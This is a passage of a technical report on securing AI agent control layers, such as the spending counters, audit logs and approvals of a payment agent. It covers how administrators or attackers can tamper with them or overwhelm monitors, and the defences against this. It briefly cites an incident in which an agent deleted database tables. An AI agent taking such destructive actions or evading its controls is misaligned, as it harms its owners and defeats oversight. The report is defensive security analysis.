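Agreement among the copies does not keep their data secret. Each copy holds the records in readable form, so one compromised copy can leak them while it answers every request correctly. Adding copies increases this risk. If each of four independent copies has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one can leak the data is 3.9%.

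Laws and colleagues therefore exclude confidentiality from the guarantees of the Byzantine version, and monitoring and auditing do not address it either. The same limit applies to one of the attacks they count under forbidden contact, in which the database copies an agent's one-time keys and passes them to an attacker. A single replica could still do this under Byzantine replication, because it can read the keys without agreement from the other replicas.

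Secret sharing can protect some data by splitting it so that no single machine holds all of it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Lit Protocol, a network in which no machine has a complete signing key. When an agent requests an action, the network produces a signature only if enough machines take part, and they can first check conditions that the key's owner has set. A company could protect payment authority this way, so that data stolen from one machine would not be enough to make a payment. Counters are harder to protect, because the copies have to read them to apply the rules. Castro and Liskov likewise limit secret sharing to data that the service doesn't need to process.

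### Two people for one command

Byzantine replication stops a compromised copy from changing the state by itself, but it doesn't stop an administrator from misusing a valid command. If an authorised administrator sends a command to reset a counter, all four copies will correctly reset it. SAGA, for example, lets owners reset their agents' contact counters. Protection against misuse has to come from rules about who may give such commands.

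NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last updated August 2025), the US federal catalogue of security controls, contains several such rules. One is separation of duties, which divides work among different people so that misuse requires them to cooperate. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. In the payment example, whoever can change the counters should have no rights over the log.

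Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone if they detect any of these. NIST lists seven enhancements that an organisation can add to the basic control.

| Enhancement | What it requires | Effect for the payment agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write-once storage media | Nobody can overwrite a stored entry |
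| AU-9(2) | A physically separate system | Taking over the control layer's machine does not expose the stored log |
| AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection | Readers can detect changes |
| AU-9(4) | Only some privileged users may manage logging | Most administrators can't switch it off |
| AU-9(5) | Two people must approve moving or deleting records | One administrator can't delete the log alone |
| AU-9(6) | Read-only access for some privileged users | They can investigate but not erase |
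| AU-9(7) | A different operating system | One operating-system flaw does not expose both machines |

The second, fifth and seventh enhancements apply the same idea as independent copies by separating machines, people and software respectively. NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists separate storage and cryptographic protection in the high baseline but does not list two-person approval in any baseline. A system can therefore meet the high baseline even if one administrator can delete its log.

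AU-9 also covers only audit information. A company could require two people to approve deleting the log and still let one person reset the counters. The relevant enhancement for the counters is AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve whichever privileged commands the company chooses. The company has to include "reset a counter", "restore a backup" and "change the policy" among those commands.

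Software can enforce such a rule with signatures. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a governance decision about an agent takes effect only with valid signatures from *k* of *n* registered people. In tests with three people and 1,000 decisions per scenario, the software rejected every decision with too few signatures and never counted one person's key twice. An attacker needs *k* keys to force a decision through, while *n* − *k* + 1 people can block one by refusing to sign. If one of three people is ill, the company can still make decisions when the rule requires two signatures, but not when it requires three.

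The tests show that the software counts signatures correctly, but not that the signers act independently. At Opexus, the two dismissed engineers were twin brothers, and a jury convicted one of them of conspiracy. A two-person rule that accepted both of them as approvers would have given little protection. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. SPARTA's *AU-9(5)* page, part of a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, links the enhancement to a stricter rule for people who can command a spacecraft, which requires two authorised people to be present for all access and actions.

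Two-person approval slows people down in an emergency, and NIST does not require it for audit information when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. For a control layer, it makes sense to let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it or lift a restriction. A small company with a single administrator could give the second key to someone outside, such as its accountant. This would cost much less than keeping four independent copies of the database, because the accountant would not have to run any servers. But it works only if the database accepts resets only through the approval software, because an administrator who can edit the stored files directly does not need a second signature.

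## When it is enough to discover tampering afterwards

A two-person rule prevents a reset, while a log with outside witnesses reveals one afterwards. The log usually costs less, and it is enough if the agent can do little harm before someone stops it or if the company can undo the harm.

### How much gets through before the agent stops

If an agent acts *r* times a second, and *D* seconds pass between the tampering and the moment someone stops the agent, up to

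*r* × *D*

actions can go ahead on false records. Take a busy agent that makes one payment a second. The table applies the formula to the 100-millisecond monitor and the client audits that Laws and colleagues tested, and to a company that checks its log once an hour. It uses two payment sizes. One is the €5,000 cap from the payment example. The other is 24 US cents, the average payment in x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services. According to *A402* (2026), x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months.

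| Check | Delay | Payments exposed | At 24 cents each | At €5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 | 2 cents | €500 |
| Client audit | 23 seconds on average | 23 | $5.52 | €115,000 |
| Hourly log check | Up to an hour | Up to 3,600 | Up to $864 | Up to €18 million |

A tenth of a payment means about one act of tampering in ten lets a payment through. This assumes the monitor reads the altered record itself. If the database only reports a false total, at least one payment gets through before the monitor detects the tampering. The hourly figure is a maximum. Tampering at a random moment goes undetected for half an hour on average, but an attacker who knows the schedule will act just after a check.

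The first two delays end when the software detects the attack, but the agent can keep making payments until something stops it. If the alarm goes to an employee who takes ten minutes to respond, the exposure rises to about 600 payments with the monitor and 623 with the audits, so the monitor loses almost all its advantage. A fast monitor is therefore worth having only if it can stop the agent automatically. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity and ends its sessions at the gateway. In his design, this stops the agent even if its program keeps running, because it has no other way to act.

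The 23 seconds come from a test in which the attacker interfered with 30% of requests, so only about seven of the 23 payments would be false. An attacker who interferes less often stays hidden for longer but gains nothing by it. If each attack lets one false payment through, the expected number before discovery is the attack rate α multiplied by the number of requests in that time. With one request a second and three effective checks every 15 seconds, this is

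15α / [1 − (1 − α)³].

The result is 15 payments if the attacker interferes with every request, seven at 30% of requests, and about five at 1% or 0.1%. Client audits therefore limit the damage from random interference quite well. But if an operator resets only one agent's counter, the auditors' test accounts do not reveal it, and *D* has no upper limit.

### Limits and holds outside the operator's reach

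A limit that does not depend on the altered records caps the loss however long the tampering goes undiscovered. The payment rules in Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol require each agent's signed credential to state a maximum amount and a currency. Wiping the counters does not change the credential, so the cap on each payment still holds, but the cap on the day's total fails because the protocol uses its records to add up the payments.

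Someone outside the company can keep that total. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes purchases by agents whose money sits in a wallet with a spending limit enforced on a blockchain. A bank could do the same for an ordinary account. With an outside limit of €10,000 a day, a company that checks its logs hourly could lose €10,000 between checks instead of €18 million, even if someone has reset every counter the company owns.

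Delaying settlement helps in a different way, by giving the company time to cancel. If payments of *m* euros each become final *H* seconds after approval, the company loses at most

*r* × max(0, *D* − *H*) × *m*,

where *D* now includes the time to cancel them. If *H* is a day and *D* is an hour, the loss is zero.

The usual x402 payment has no such delay, and the payer cannot reverse it. Mohammadkhani and colleagues consider this right for small purchases of data but wrong for flights or repairs. Their protocol therefore puts the buyer's money in escrow, an account that neither side can freely draw on. The seller receives the money after evidence of delivery, but the buyer can take it back if the hold expires first. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found in blockchain records that agents already receive payments in both ways.

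A hold protects the company only if the person who altered the records cannot end it. In the escrow protocol, the operator decides when to release the money, and Mohammadkhani and colleagues assume the operator will not invent evidence of delivery. A dishonest operator could pay the seller within seconds. The protocol's optional mode pays sellers immediately and draws any refunds from a reserve the operator controls.

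Many other actions cannot be put on hold. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database record before an agent overwrites it. The company can then restore its own data, but nobody can recall a sent e-mail, so the system's basic rules should require a person to approve irreversible actions that reach outside the company. Laws and colleagues make a similar distinction among their attacks. Reinstalling a clean component restores an owner's control over an agent, but it does not undo contact that a malicious agent has already made or stop a thief from using stolen passwords.

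### The arguments for detection and for prevention

Detection adds little overhead, since monitoring slowed SAGA far less than Byzantine replication did. Detection also catches honest mistakes that a rule about who may write to the database won't stop, such as restoring an old backup.

Detecting tampering afterwards also helps a company recover. Staff who know which records changed, and when, can repair only those. A company that relies entirely on prevention may not learn when prevention has failed. Podala Narasimha expects preventive controls to be misconfigured or bypassed at some point, and includes detection to limit how long an intruder can stay.

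Detection plausibly deters most employees, as its defenders argue, because an administrator has a salary and a reputation to lose. But in the Opexus case, Muneeb Akhter, a dismissed employee with a criminal record, asked how to clear the logs. He seems to have cared about the evidence, yet he went on deleting databases. Deterrence is even weaker against a thief using an administrator's stolen password, because the log names the administrator.

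Prevention is the only adequate protection when the operator is willing to be caught and the action can't be undone. Some regulations also require prevention. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks after execution cannot satisfy these regulations. They treat such checks as a fallback for when the organisation cannot intercept actions, for example when another company's agent supplies only logs.

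Treating tampering and harm as separate events resolves much of the disagreement. An administrator can still reset a counter, but if the decision program compares its counters with a verified log before each payment, it detects the change and blocks the next payment. The tamper-evident storage that Fernandez recommends is therefore adequate when the log is checked before each payment, but not when an auditor reads it once a quarter, because that is too late to stop the payments.

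Checking before each action does not work against someone who controls the program that performs the check. To defend against that person, a company needs protected hardware, independent copies of the program, or a limit that someone else enforces. The company can also stop using the agent's history to decide what to allow. Fernandez provides a setting for this, autonomy level 0, for equipment where a wrong action has irreversible consequences. At that level, the protocol refuses every attempt to operate the equipment and calculates no score, so an attacker gains nothing by wiping the agent's history.

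### What to do after a failed check

Most designs specify what happens if the decision program gets no answer. *Faramesh* (2026), for example, describes a control layer that refuses the action after a crash or timeout. A failed check is different because the database has returned a wrong answer. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents from many organisations, covers this case. Its software checks the sequence of events for gaps, duplicates and mismatched hashes. If it finds a gap or a mismatch, it should block new high-risk actions rather than guess at the current state.

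For the payment agent, failing closed means no payment goes out until the company has repaired the records. Staff should first copy the database and the log as they are, since repairs will overwrite the evidence. They should also change any password or key the attacker may have used, or the attacker can repeat the deletion.

The control layer can then rebuild its counters from the log. The system in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) does this after every restart, in less than two seconds, and accepts no requests until it has finished. It replays whatever log has survived, which is appropriate after a crash. After tampering, the company has to verify the log against an outside head first. Otherwise the layer would rebuild false counters from an altered log. *Matoi* (2026) describes a stricter recovery for stored evidence about an agent's actions. The software repeats its original checks on the full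 evidence and does not accept a saved hash alone. If the issuer or scope does not match, it refuses to recover and does not start again with an empty history.

Some records may be permanently lost. Suppose the payment agent's log verifies up to the second record, when the agent had spent €7,000, and all later records are missing. The safe assumption is that the agent has spent the remaining €3,000 and that the layer has refused it three times. The bank's statement can correct the assumed spending, but no outside record shows the refusals.

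Under the Agent Control Protocol's default rules, this worst case is fairly mild. The layer can wait five minutes, after which the request counts no longer matter. With three refusals assumed in place of the lost history, the company must then have a person approve ordinary transfers for a day, while low-risk reads still pass.

An approval that looks unused may have been used, because the record of its use may be among those missing. The company should therefore revoke all outstanding approvals, check for each payment at the bank, and ask the manager again only where the bank has no record of it. After a crash, Tong and colleagues' protocol likewise never assumes that a missing reply means nothing happened. It either looks up the outcome or repeats the identical request under its old identifier. Podala Narasimha's approvals expire and each applies to one exact call, which keeps the number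 outstanding small. *Stop Means Stop* notes that a compromised approver can still issue valid approvals, so if the attacker may have the manager's key, the company has to replace it before asking for new ones.

Restarting should require more authority than stopping. Ahn requires an independent approver to confirm that staff have removed the cause and reset the permissions. *OpenAgenet* also does not automatically resume requests rejected during the suspension, and the client has to confirm each one again. Without this rule, an agent that had queued 300 payments during a five-minute stop could send them all at once, including some for invoices an employee had meanwhile paid by hand.

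### When stopping does harm

Refusing to act is safe for a payment agent because a late invoice rarely hurts anyone. But Ahn points out in *Just AI Governance* that suddenly stopping a vehicle or medical device can create a new danger. The proposal therefore separates blocking the prohibited action, which should happen at once, from what the system does next. In finance, the system may then cancel the transaction, withdraw the agent's access or wait for approval. A vehicle or medical device should switch to a restricted mode or to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified.

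A controller that takes over after tampering must be able to work without the lost history. If it reads its limits from the same database, it inherits the false records. A system with no controller that can work without that history may have to continue from the last verified state, which can be out of date. In *ConfGuard*, the maintenance monitor, Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the trusted history only at inspections, to stop an attacker from gradually shifting it. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the share of readings from healthy machines in which the attacker could cause a false alarm fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the share was 65.5%, slightly worse than the original 63.8%, because the old snapshot no longer described the machine.

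The attacker may also want the agent to stop. Arunkumar and colleagues distorted the sensor data to make their monitor refer as many decisions as possible to a person, and it referred 96.1% of decisions. They estimated that this cost $43 per decision in staff time, compared with a total of $6.90 in normal operation, and the agent did no useful maintenance work.

They offer no defence, but they note that the attack is easy to detect because it raises the referral rate to 96%, while the monitor's settings keep the average for healthy data to 5% or less. They suggest limiting how often each machine can trigger a referral, but have not tested this. A limit leaves a hard choice about what to do once the monitor reaches it, because letting the agent act without review allows the attacker to bypass the monitor, while blocking the agent allows the attacker to stop its work.

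Forced stops can still be much cheaper than leaving the agent undefended. When attackers distorted both the sensor data and the manuals, the same cost model gave $1,065 per decision for an undefended agent and $55 for one with the monitors in place. That comparison depends on the cost of a machine failure, so a hospital or a power station would need its own figures.

Referring everything to people is also impractical at high volume. At one payment a second and two minutes per review, a company would need 120 reviewers working without a break. A busy payment agent should therefore queue its payments after a failed check, and staff should review only the urgent ones. An attacker may also get a harmful request approved by flooding reviewers with harmless ones until they tire.

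### The four approaches compared

The table covers a good version of each approach. The tamper-evident log has outside witnesses, and the decision program checks its counters against the log before every payment. The protected hardware runs current firmware, encrypts the stored state and uses a trusted counter. Under divided trust, four operators each run a copy of the program and the state, and the bank requires signatures from two copies. "Neither" means the approach neither prevents nor detects the tampering. The entries are deductions from the designs, since nobody has tested all four approaches against the same attackers.

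| Approach | Database administrator | Host administrator | Person with physical access | Colluding operators | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume and declare | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Everyone who can reach the state |
| Tamper-evident log | Detects altered counters before the next payment | Detects changes to old records, but not false new ones | Same as the host administrator | Detects changes to old records unless enough witnesses join in | The host administrator and most witnesses |
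| Protected hardware | Prevents false state, but deletion stops the agent | Prevents changes, but not a shutdown | Neither, on processors with known physical attacks | Prevents changes unless they have physical access or approve the program | The chip maker, the server's guards and whoever approves the program |
| Divided trust | Prevents changes through one copy | Prevents changes through one copy | Prevents changes through one site | Prevents changes through one copy, and neither if they control two | Three of the four operators, and the people who approve commands |

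No approach covers every column. The main reason to combine them is that one can protect where another is weak. The log is weakest against the host administrator, whom the hardware excludes. Someone with simple tools and an hour alone with the server is the greatest threat to the hardware, but independent operators in other buildings limit what that person can achieve.

### A design for a payment agent

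The agent in this design pays invoices under the rules from the start of the report, with at most €5,000 a payment and €10,000 a day. The company keeps its log in an ordinary database. Four outside parties act as witnesses, for example the auditor, the bank, a business partner and a second cloud provider. Each payment then goes through these steps:

1. The decision program sends the witnesses a new random number and asks for the latest log head. It waits for three signed replies and takes the most recent head.
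2. It verifies the log against that head and compares the counters with the log. If anything differs, it stops.
3. It applies the rules, writes the decision and the new totals to the log, and waits until three witnesses have accepted the new head.
4. It signs the payment and sends it to the bank, which will execute it on the next working day.
5. The bank applies its own limit of €12,000 a day.
6. Every hour, a program run by the finance department compares the pending payments with the invoices, the managers' signed approvals and the log. It can cancel payments but can't make them.

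The witnesses protect against rollback as well as rewriting. If only one of the four is dishonest, any three replies include one from an honest witness with the latest head. The random number stops an operator from replaying old replies. The company makes only a few payments a day, so it can wait for the witnesses and doesn't need a separate hardware counter.

The decision program runs in a confidential virtual machine that has no administrator login. It receives its signing key only after attestation. Without these protections, the host administrator could take the key and write false records that the witnesses would accept.

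Two people must approve a new version of the program, a change of policy, a restored backup or a reset counter. At least one of them works outside the IT department. Either can stop the agent without the other's approval.

The bank's limit and next-day execution work even if all the other parts fail. The bank has to enforce both, because a corrupted decision program would request immediate payment. The bank's limit is slightly above the company's own, so an ordinary day never triggers it and a payment that reaches it is a warning. Executing payments a day later gives the hourly check plenty of time to find tampering before the money leaves, so detection is enough for most of what gets past the other controls.

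Two approvers who cooperate can still install a program that doesn't enforce the rules, and someone with physical access may be able to extract its key. In either case, the attackers could send the bank payment orders worth up to €12,000 a day. The finance check should catch these payments before the bank executes them. If someone has compromised that check too, the company could lose €60,000 in a working week before anyone reads the statement. The design also does little against a false invoice that satisfies every rule. Podala Narasimha lists harmful actions that comply with the policy as a residual risk and leaves them to human reviewers.

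The design makes the agent easier to stop. A database administrator can halt all payments by deleting the log, and payments also halt if any two witnesses go offline. The company therefore needs a way to pay urgent invoices by hand, with credentials the agent never uses.

For a budget of €10,000 a day, the bank's two rules and the finance check provide most of the protection at little cost. A company could reasonably start with those and add the witnesses next. The protected hardware becomes worthwhile when the amounts are larger or payments must be final immediately.

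### What measurements would settle the disagreement

The most important unknown is how often anyone alters a control layer's records. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected annual loss for the busy agent with €5,000 payments is up to €180,000 with an hourly check and €5 with a monitor that stops the agent at once. On money alone, replacing the hourly check with the monitor would clearly be worth the cost, but moving from the monitor to Byzantine replication would not. If a person takes ten minutes to respond to the monitor, the expected loss rises to €30,000. Response times in real deployments therefore matter as much as the detection delays that researchers report.

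Those delays also need to be measured against a targeted attack. Laws and colleagues tested a controller that corrupted requests at random. A better test would give an attacker a database administrator's rights and one task, such as getting a single extra payment past the limit.

Ahn defines several of the measures such a test needs, including the share of prohibited actions that take effect, the share of permitted actions the layer wrongly blocks, the time to reach a safe state, and the share of restarts with complete approval records. Ahn has not collected any data, and the proposed list of attacks includes abusive overrides by operators but not the deletion of history.

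With that attack added, researchers could run the same payments through a system that checks its records afterwards and one that checks them before acting. For each system, they would compare the money that nobody could recover with the cost of delaying legitimate payments. The results will probably differ between an agent that buys data for 24 cents and one that pays invoices, so the test should cover both.

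## How to state the risk so that others can act on it

Until someone measures how often operators tamper with stored state, a company considering a control layer has to judge the risk from what the designer discloses. Fernandez discloses the risk for the Agent Control Protocol, but buyers could easily miss the passage, and it gives them little to act on.

### Where the protocol declares the risk

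Section 9.3 of the paper, "Declared Residual Risks", has five entries, which cover theft of an institution's root key, collusion between institutions, faulty implementations, the authority that vouches for institutions' keys, and threats inside the agent's reasoning, such as planted instructions. Deletion of the history appears only in section 19.5, where Fernandez calls it a declared residual risk. Section 9 refers readers to section 19 for the formal model, so a careful reader will find it. But a purchasing manager who copies the five entries into the company's list of risks will leave out one that can void the daily budget, the cooldown and the single-use approvals all at once.

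The closest entry is the one on faulty implementations, where Fernandez warns that software with prohibited behaviours can compromise every guarantee. It does not cover an administrator who deletes the history of a correct implementation.

Business partners have even less information. Every conforming implementation must offer a public web address where anyone can look up its conformance before connecting. The reply contains the conformance level, the specifications it implements, any extensions, and the date of the declaration, but not how the deployment stores its history.

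Fernandez also sorts deployments into three tiers by storage. Tier 1, for development, keeps everything in the program's memory. Tier 2 uses a database that survives a restart. Tier 3, for regulated industries, adds a hash-chained audit log and requires the Boundary Activation Rate monitor. The reply does not include the tier either, so two deployments at conformance level 2 could give identical replies even if one loses its history at every restart. Tier 3 is not yet complete because it relies on the planned specification for tamper-evident state.

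An auditor who does find section 19.5 reads that the guarantees "collapse". This is too strong, because the ban on restricted accounts and the cap on each payment survive a wipe. It is also too vague to compare with other risks, because it doesn't give how much money is at risk, how long discovery would take or who is responsible.

Podala Narasimha's paper on Kubernetes agents has a similar gap. His design trusts the gateway, the policy engines, the identity provider and the cluster's control plane, but of these he lists only the policy engines among the residual risks.

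Some of his other entries are more useful, because they name the protection that remains. For example, the agent has to send data to the company that runs its language model, so he points to contracts and to rules on where that company may store the data. If an injected agent writes misleading summaries, he says the only control is the quality of human review. Both he and Fernandez could have found their omissions by writing a residual-risk entry for each component on their own lists of trusted components.

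### Giving the assumption an owner

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a procedure for assumptions like this one. The vendor writes a document that describes the threats, the product's security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. Each assumption must lead to at least one "objective for the operational environment", a task for the people who install and run the product, and the manuals must explain how to carry it out. Vendors may make assumptions only about the environment, not the product itself, because evaluators accept assumptions as true without testing them.

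This rule would settle whether history integrity is an assumption or a property the protocol enforces, since Fernandez treats it as both. If the state backend is part of the product, the evaluators have to test whether it resists tampering. If it is part of the environment, the customer is responsible for history integrity. That responsibility could be worded as follows: "Only the decision program's account can change the enforcement state. Before using a restored backup, staff re-enter all spending, refusals and revocations since the backup was made."

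A certificate does not show that a particular customer has carried out these tasks. A vendor can also exclude the risk by assumption. The standard set of requirements for network devices, for example, assumes that security administrators are trustworthy and act in the organisation's interest. Certifying a control layer on that assumption would give no assurance against the privileged operator.

US federal agencies also require a named person to accept the remaining risk. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a senior manager called the authorising official receives the system's security plan, assessment results, and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them. The official decides whether the agency can tolerate the remaining risk, and may not delegate that decision. An authorisation can carry conditions and an end date, and certain events can reopen it. Section 19.5 alone would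 not give an official enough information to make that decision.

### How a rating system can lose the risk

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) publishes *Controls for agentic systems*, a framework for organisations that have to assess many agents. It divides controls into those a team must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and good practice for high-risk systems. The framework's register may include risks with no known effective control, and the development team then has to decide whether it can accept them. GovTech lists stolen credentials and configuration mistakes among the common sources of residual risk, and either can expose a state backend.

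*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a method in which a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and risks that reach both minimums require explicit controls. In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 applicable risks, but only 10 reach both minimums. Developers declare their agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, and a central team audits the forms.

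Another of their examples is an agent that builds web applications. They score the risk that the agent deletes database tables at 3 for impact, because the application never reaches live use, and at 4 for likelihood, citing the Replit incident. The company's minimum is 3 for each score, so the team has to address the risk.

An administrator's deletion of a control layer's history would probably score lower for likelihood than planted instructions on websites, which Khoo and colleagues gave the top score partly because the attacker needs no access. Deleting the history takes administrative rights, and there is no confirmed case of it, so a team could reasonably choose 2. A bank might give the same risk 5 for impact. But if a risk needs an explicit control only when its likelihood is at least 3, this one needs none, however high its impact.

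This filter saves work on ordinary risks but is unsuitable for this one. The team scored its other risks assuming that the control layer works, so a deleted history makes those scores wrong as well. An organisation that uses the framework should therefore keep any risk that can disable its controls, even if its likelihood falls below the minimum. It should also remember that its administrators already have the access an outsider would have to steal.

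### What the EU AI Act will require

For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act puts risk reduction before disclosure. Article 9 requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it) to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably address through design or technical information.

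Three other articles bear on stored state:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It does not expressly require a tamper-evident log.
- Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. They must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and store the logs.
- Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

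If a control layer is part of a high-risk system and an administrator can edit its counters, the provider would have to say so in the instructions for use, where the deployer's staff will look for it. Article 15 clearly covers a thief with a stolen password, but less clearly covers the deployer's own database administrator, who is not a third party and is authorised to access the database. Article 9 is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a provider that considers only outside attackers may satisfy Article 15 and still fall short of Article 9.

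These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment keeps the Act's core requirements, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, so providers still have much the same work to do.

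An agent that only pays a company's invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, and Article 9 is not meant to prevent the company's own financial losses. The company can still follow the article's steps in order.

### How well the evidence supports a claim

A company that promises to notice tampering within an hour should say what evidence supports the promise. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) proposes rules for the related problem of showing that an instruction to stop or restrict an agent has worked. It is an Internet-Draft from September 2026, a work in progress that expires in March 2027.

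Suppose the company discovers false payments and orders two gateways to stop the agent. One confirms that it received the order, but the other has not replied by the deadline. Under Abak's rules, the company must record the second order as unconfirmed. It may not report that both gateways received the order, or treat the silence as proof that the second order never arrived. Even if both gateways reply, the company has only shown receipt. It needs separate evidence that each gateway applied the order and that the payments stopped.

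Abak also calls for every overall result to state its scope and carry one of three labels: fully supported, conditionally supported or not supported. For a conditional claim, the report must name the missing evidence, and the label must appear wherever the result does. The draft does not cover conformance declarations, but the same rule would improve the Agent Control Protocol's public reply. A deployment that reported "level 3" would also have to say that its guarantees depend on an unaltered state backend, and whether anyone has checked how well that backend is protected.

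Abak rules out calling a record independent evidence if the party that produces it can rewrite it. A different program name or signing key is not enough to make an observer independent. So an audit log in the same database as the counters can't support a promise to detect tampering by that database's administrator, but the bank's own list of payments can.

### A declaration for the invoice agent

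These practices suggest nine fields for a declaration. The first is the condition that must hold, which comes from the Common Criteria. The second is who could break that condition, which anyone acting on the declaration needs to know. An authorising official needs the next four to judge whether the risk is tolerable. They are the guarantees that fail, those that survive, the time to discovery and the maximum loss. The last three come from NIST's process and are a responsible owner, a test and the events that reopen the decision.

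The table rewrites Fernandez's declaration for a company that runs the Agent Control Protocol for its invoice agent. The company keeps its counters and audit log in one database. Its only outside protections so far are the cheapest ones, the bank's two rules and the finance department's hourly check. It uses the settings Fernandez suggests for financial systems, where two refusals start a ten-minute cooldown and the third transfer to the same account within five minutes goes to a person.

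| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Only the decision program changes the enforcement state, and the database always returns the latest version |
| Who could break it | Two database administrators, the administrator of the program's machine, the staff who restore backups, the cloud provider's administrators, and anyone with one of their passwords. A failover can break it by accident |
| Guarantees lost | The €10,000 daily limit, review of the third transfer, the cooldown and the single use of approvals. Withdrawn credentials may work again after an edit or a rollback |
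| Guarantees that survive | With an intact decision program: the €5,000 cap per payment, the ban on restricted accounts, and signature and expiry checks. In any case: the bank's limit of €12,000 a day and its next-day execution |
| How and how soon the company notices | The finance department's program compares pending payments with invoices, approvals and the daily limit every hour. It does not notice a reset that leads to no improper payment |
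| Maximum exposure | Nothing if finance cancels the payments in time. If the check fails, €12,000 per working day, or €60,000 if someone reads the bank statement weekly |
| Owner | The finance director accepts the risk. The head of IT is responsible for the condition |
| Test | None yet. Planned: on a copy of the system with a test bank account, delete the counters and restore an old backup, then record which payments pass and when the check reports them |
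| Events that reopen the decision | A new administrator or database, a restore or failover, a missed hourly check, a change to the bank's rules, or the release of the protocol's specification for tamper-evident state. Otherwise, 12 months |

Nobody has run the test, so the claim that the company will notice an improper payment within an hour is only conditionally supported. The entries on lost and surviving guarantees are deductions from the protocol's rules, and the test could prove some of them wrong. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar test for his own design, in which researchers switch off the upper layers of protection one after another and check whether the next layer stops the attack by itself. For the invoice agent, this would mean disabling the control layer's counters and confirming that the bank refuses the payment that exceeds €12,000.

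The designer and the deployer each have to fill in part of the table. Fernandez could supply the condition, the guarantees the protocol loses and keeps, and a test procedure, because these are the same for every deployment with the same settings. Only the company knows who its administrators are, what its bank's rules are and how often its finance department checks. If the designer's part is left blank, each deployer has to work it out from the scoring formula.

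The full table would also help an attacker, because it shows who has access and when the next check takes place. The company could publish the condition and a hash of the full declaration as an extension in its conformance reply. It could give the full text in confidence to auditors and partners, who could then use the hash to check that the company had not quietly changed the text.

### Whether a warning is enough

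Fernandez calls the risk declared and "not a design oversight". There is a reasonable case for declaring the risk without requiring mitigation, because deployments differ in how much is at stake. If every deployer had to use witnesses or special hardware, some would have to add protection they do not need, and might run their agents without any control layer instead. A clear warning takes little effort and lets each company choose whether to add protection.

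A warning does not prevent anyone from deleting the counters. The protocol has no control against that deletion, so section 19.5 declares the full original risk. Some of that risk would be easy to remove, for example by storing explicit zeros for each new agent, so that a missing counter blocks the agent. Only the risk that remained after such changes, such as an operator writing false values, would strictly be residual.

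How far a designer or deployer must go depends on cost. British safety law uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an organisation must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone tampers with the invoice agent's records and the finance check also fails. The expected loss is then at most €600 a year, which justifies adding explicit zeros and a second approver for resets but may not justify four outside witnesses. The busy agent with €5,000 payments and an hourly log check has an expected loss of up to €180,000 a year, so few of the protections described so far would be too expensive for it. The owner's entry in the declaration should therefore list the precautions the company considered and rejected, with their costs.

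Detailed disclosure can also put a vendor at a commercial disadvantage, because a vendor that fills in all nine fields will look riskier than a competitor that fills in none, even if both products have the same weakness. Buyers can correct this by requiring the same form from every vendor and assuming the worst case for any field left blank.

Declaring the risk doesn't decide who pays when the assumption fails. In the invoice agent's case, one of the company's administrators, or a thief with an administrator's password, alters the records, and the money then leaves the company's account on a correctly signed order. The company will usually bear that loss unless its insurance or a contract provides otherwise. If it has only adopted a published specification, it may have no contract with the designer. The Agent Control Protocol includes a specification for attributing liability, but Fernandez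 leaves resolving business disputes outside the protocol. Attribution also depends on records, which the person who caused the loss may have deleted, so the company should expect to rely on records held by its bank and partners.

If the company buys the control layer from a vendor, they can attach the declaration to their contract. The vendor would be liable if a guarantee that should survive the compromise failed, for example if an €8,000 payment went through after a wipe even though the decision program was intact. The company would be liable if it broke the condition. This gives both sides a reason to check the entries before signing and puts most of the cost on the party that can prevent the loss.

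That arrangement leaves out people who are not party to the contract. If an administrator deletes the record that a customer's approval has already been used, an agent that collects payments may charge the customer twice. The customer never saw the declaration and could not have protected the database. Disclosure can be enough when the people who would lose the money have read the declaration and can act on it. A company whose agent charges customers should first make duplicate charges as unlikely as it reasonably can, and promise to refund any that still occur.
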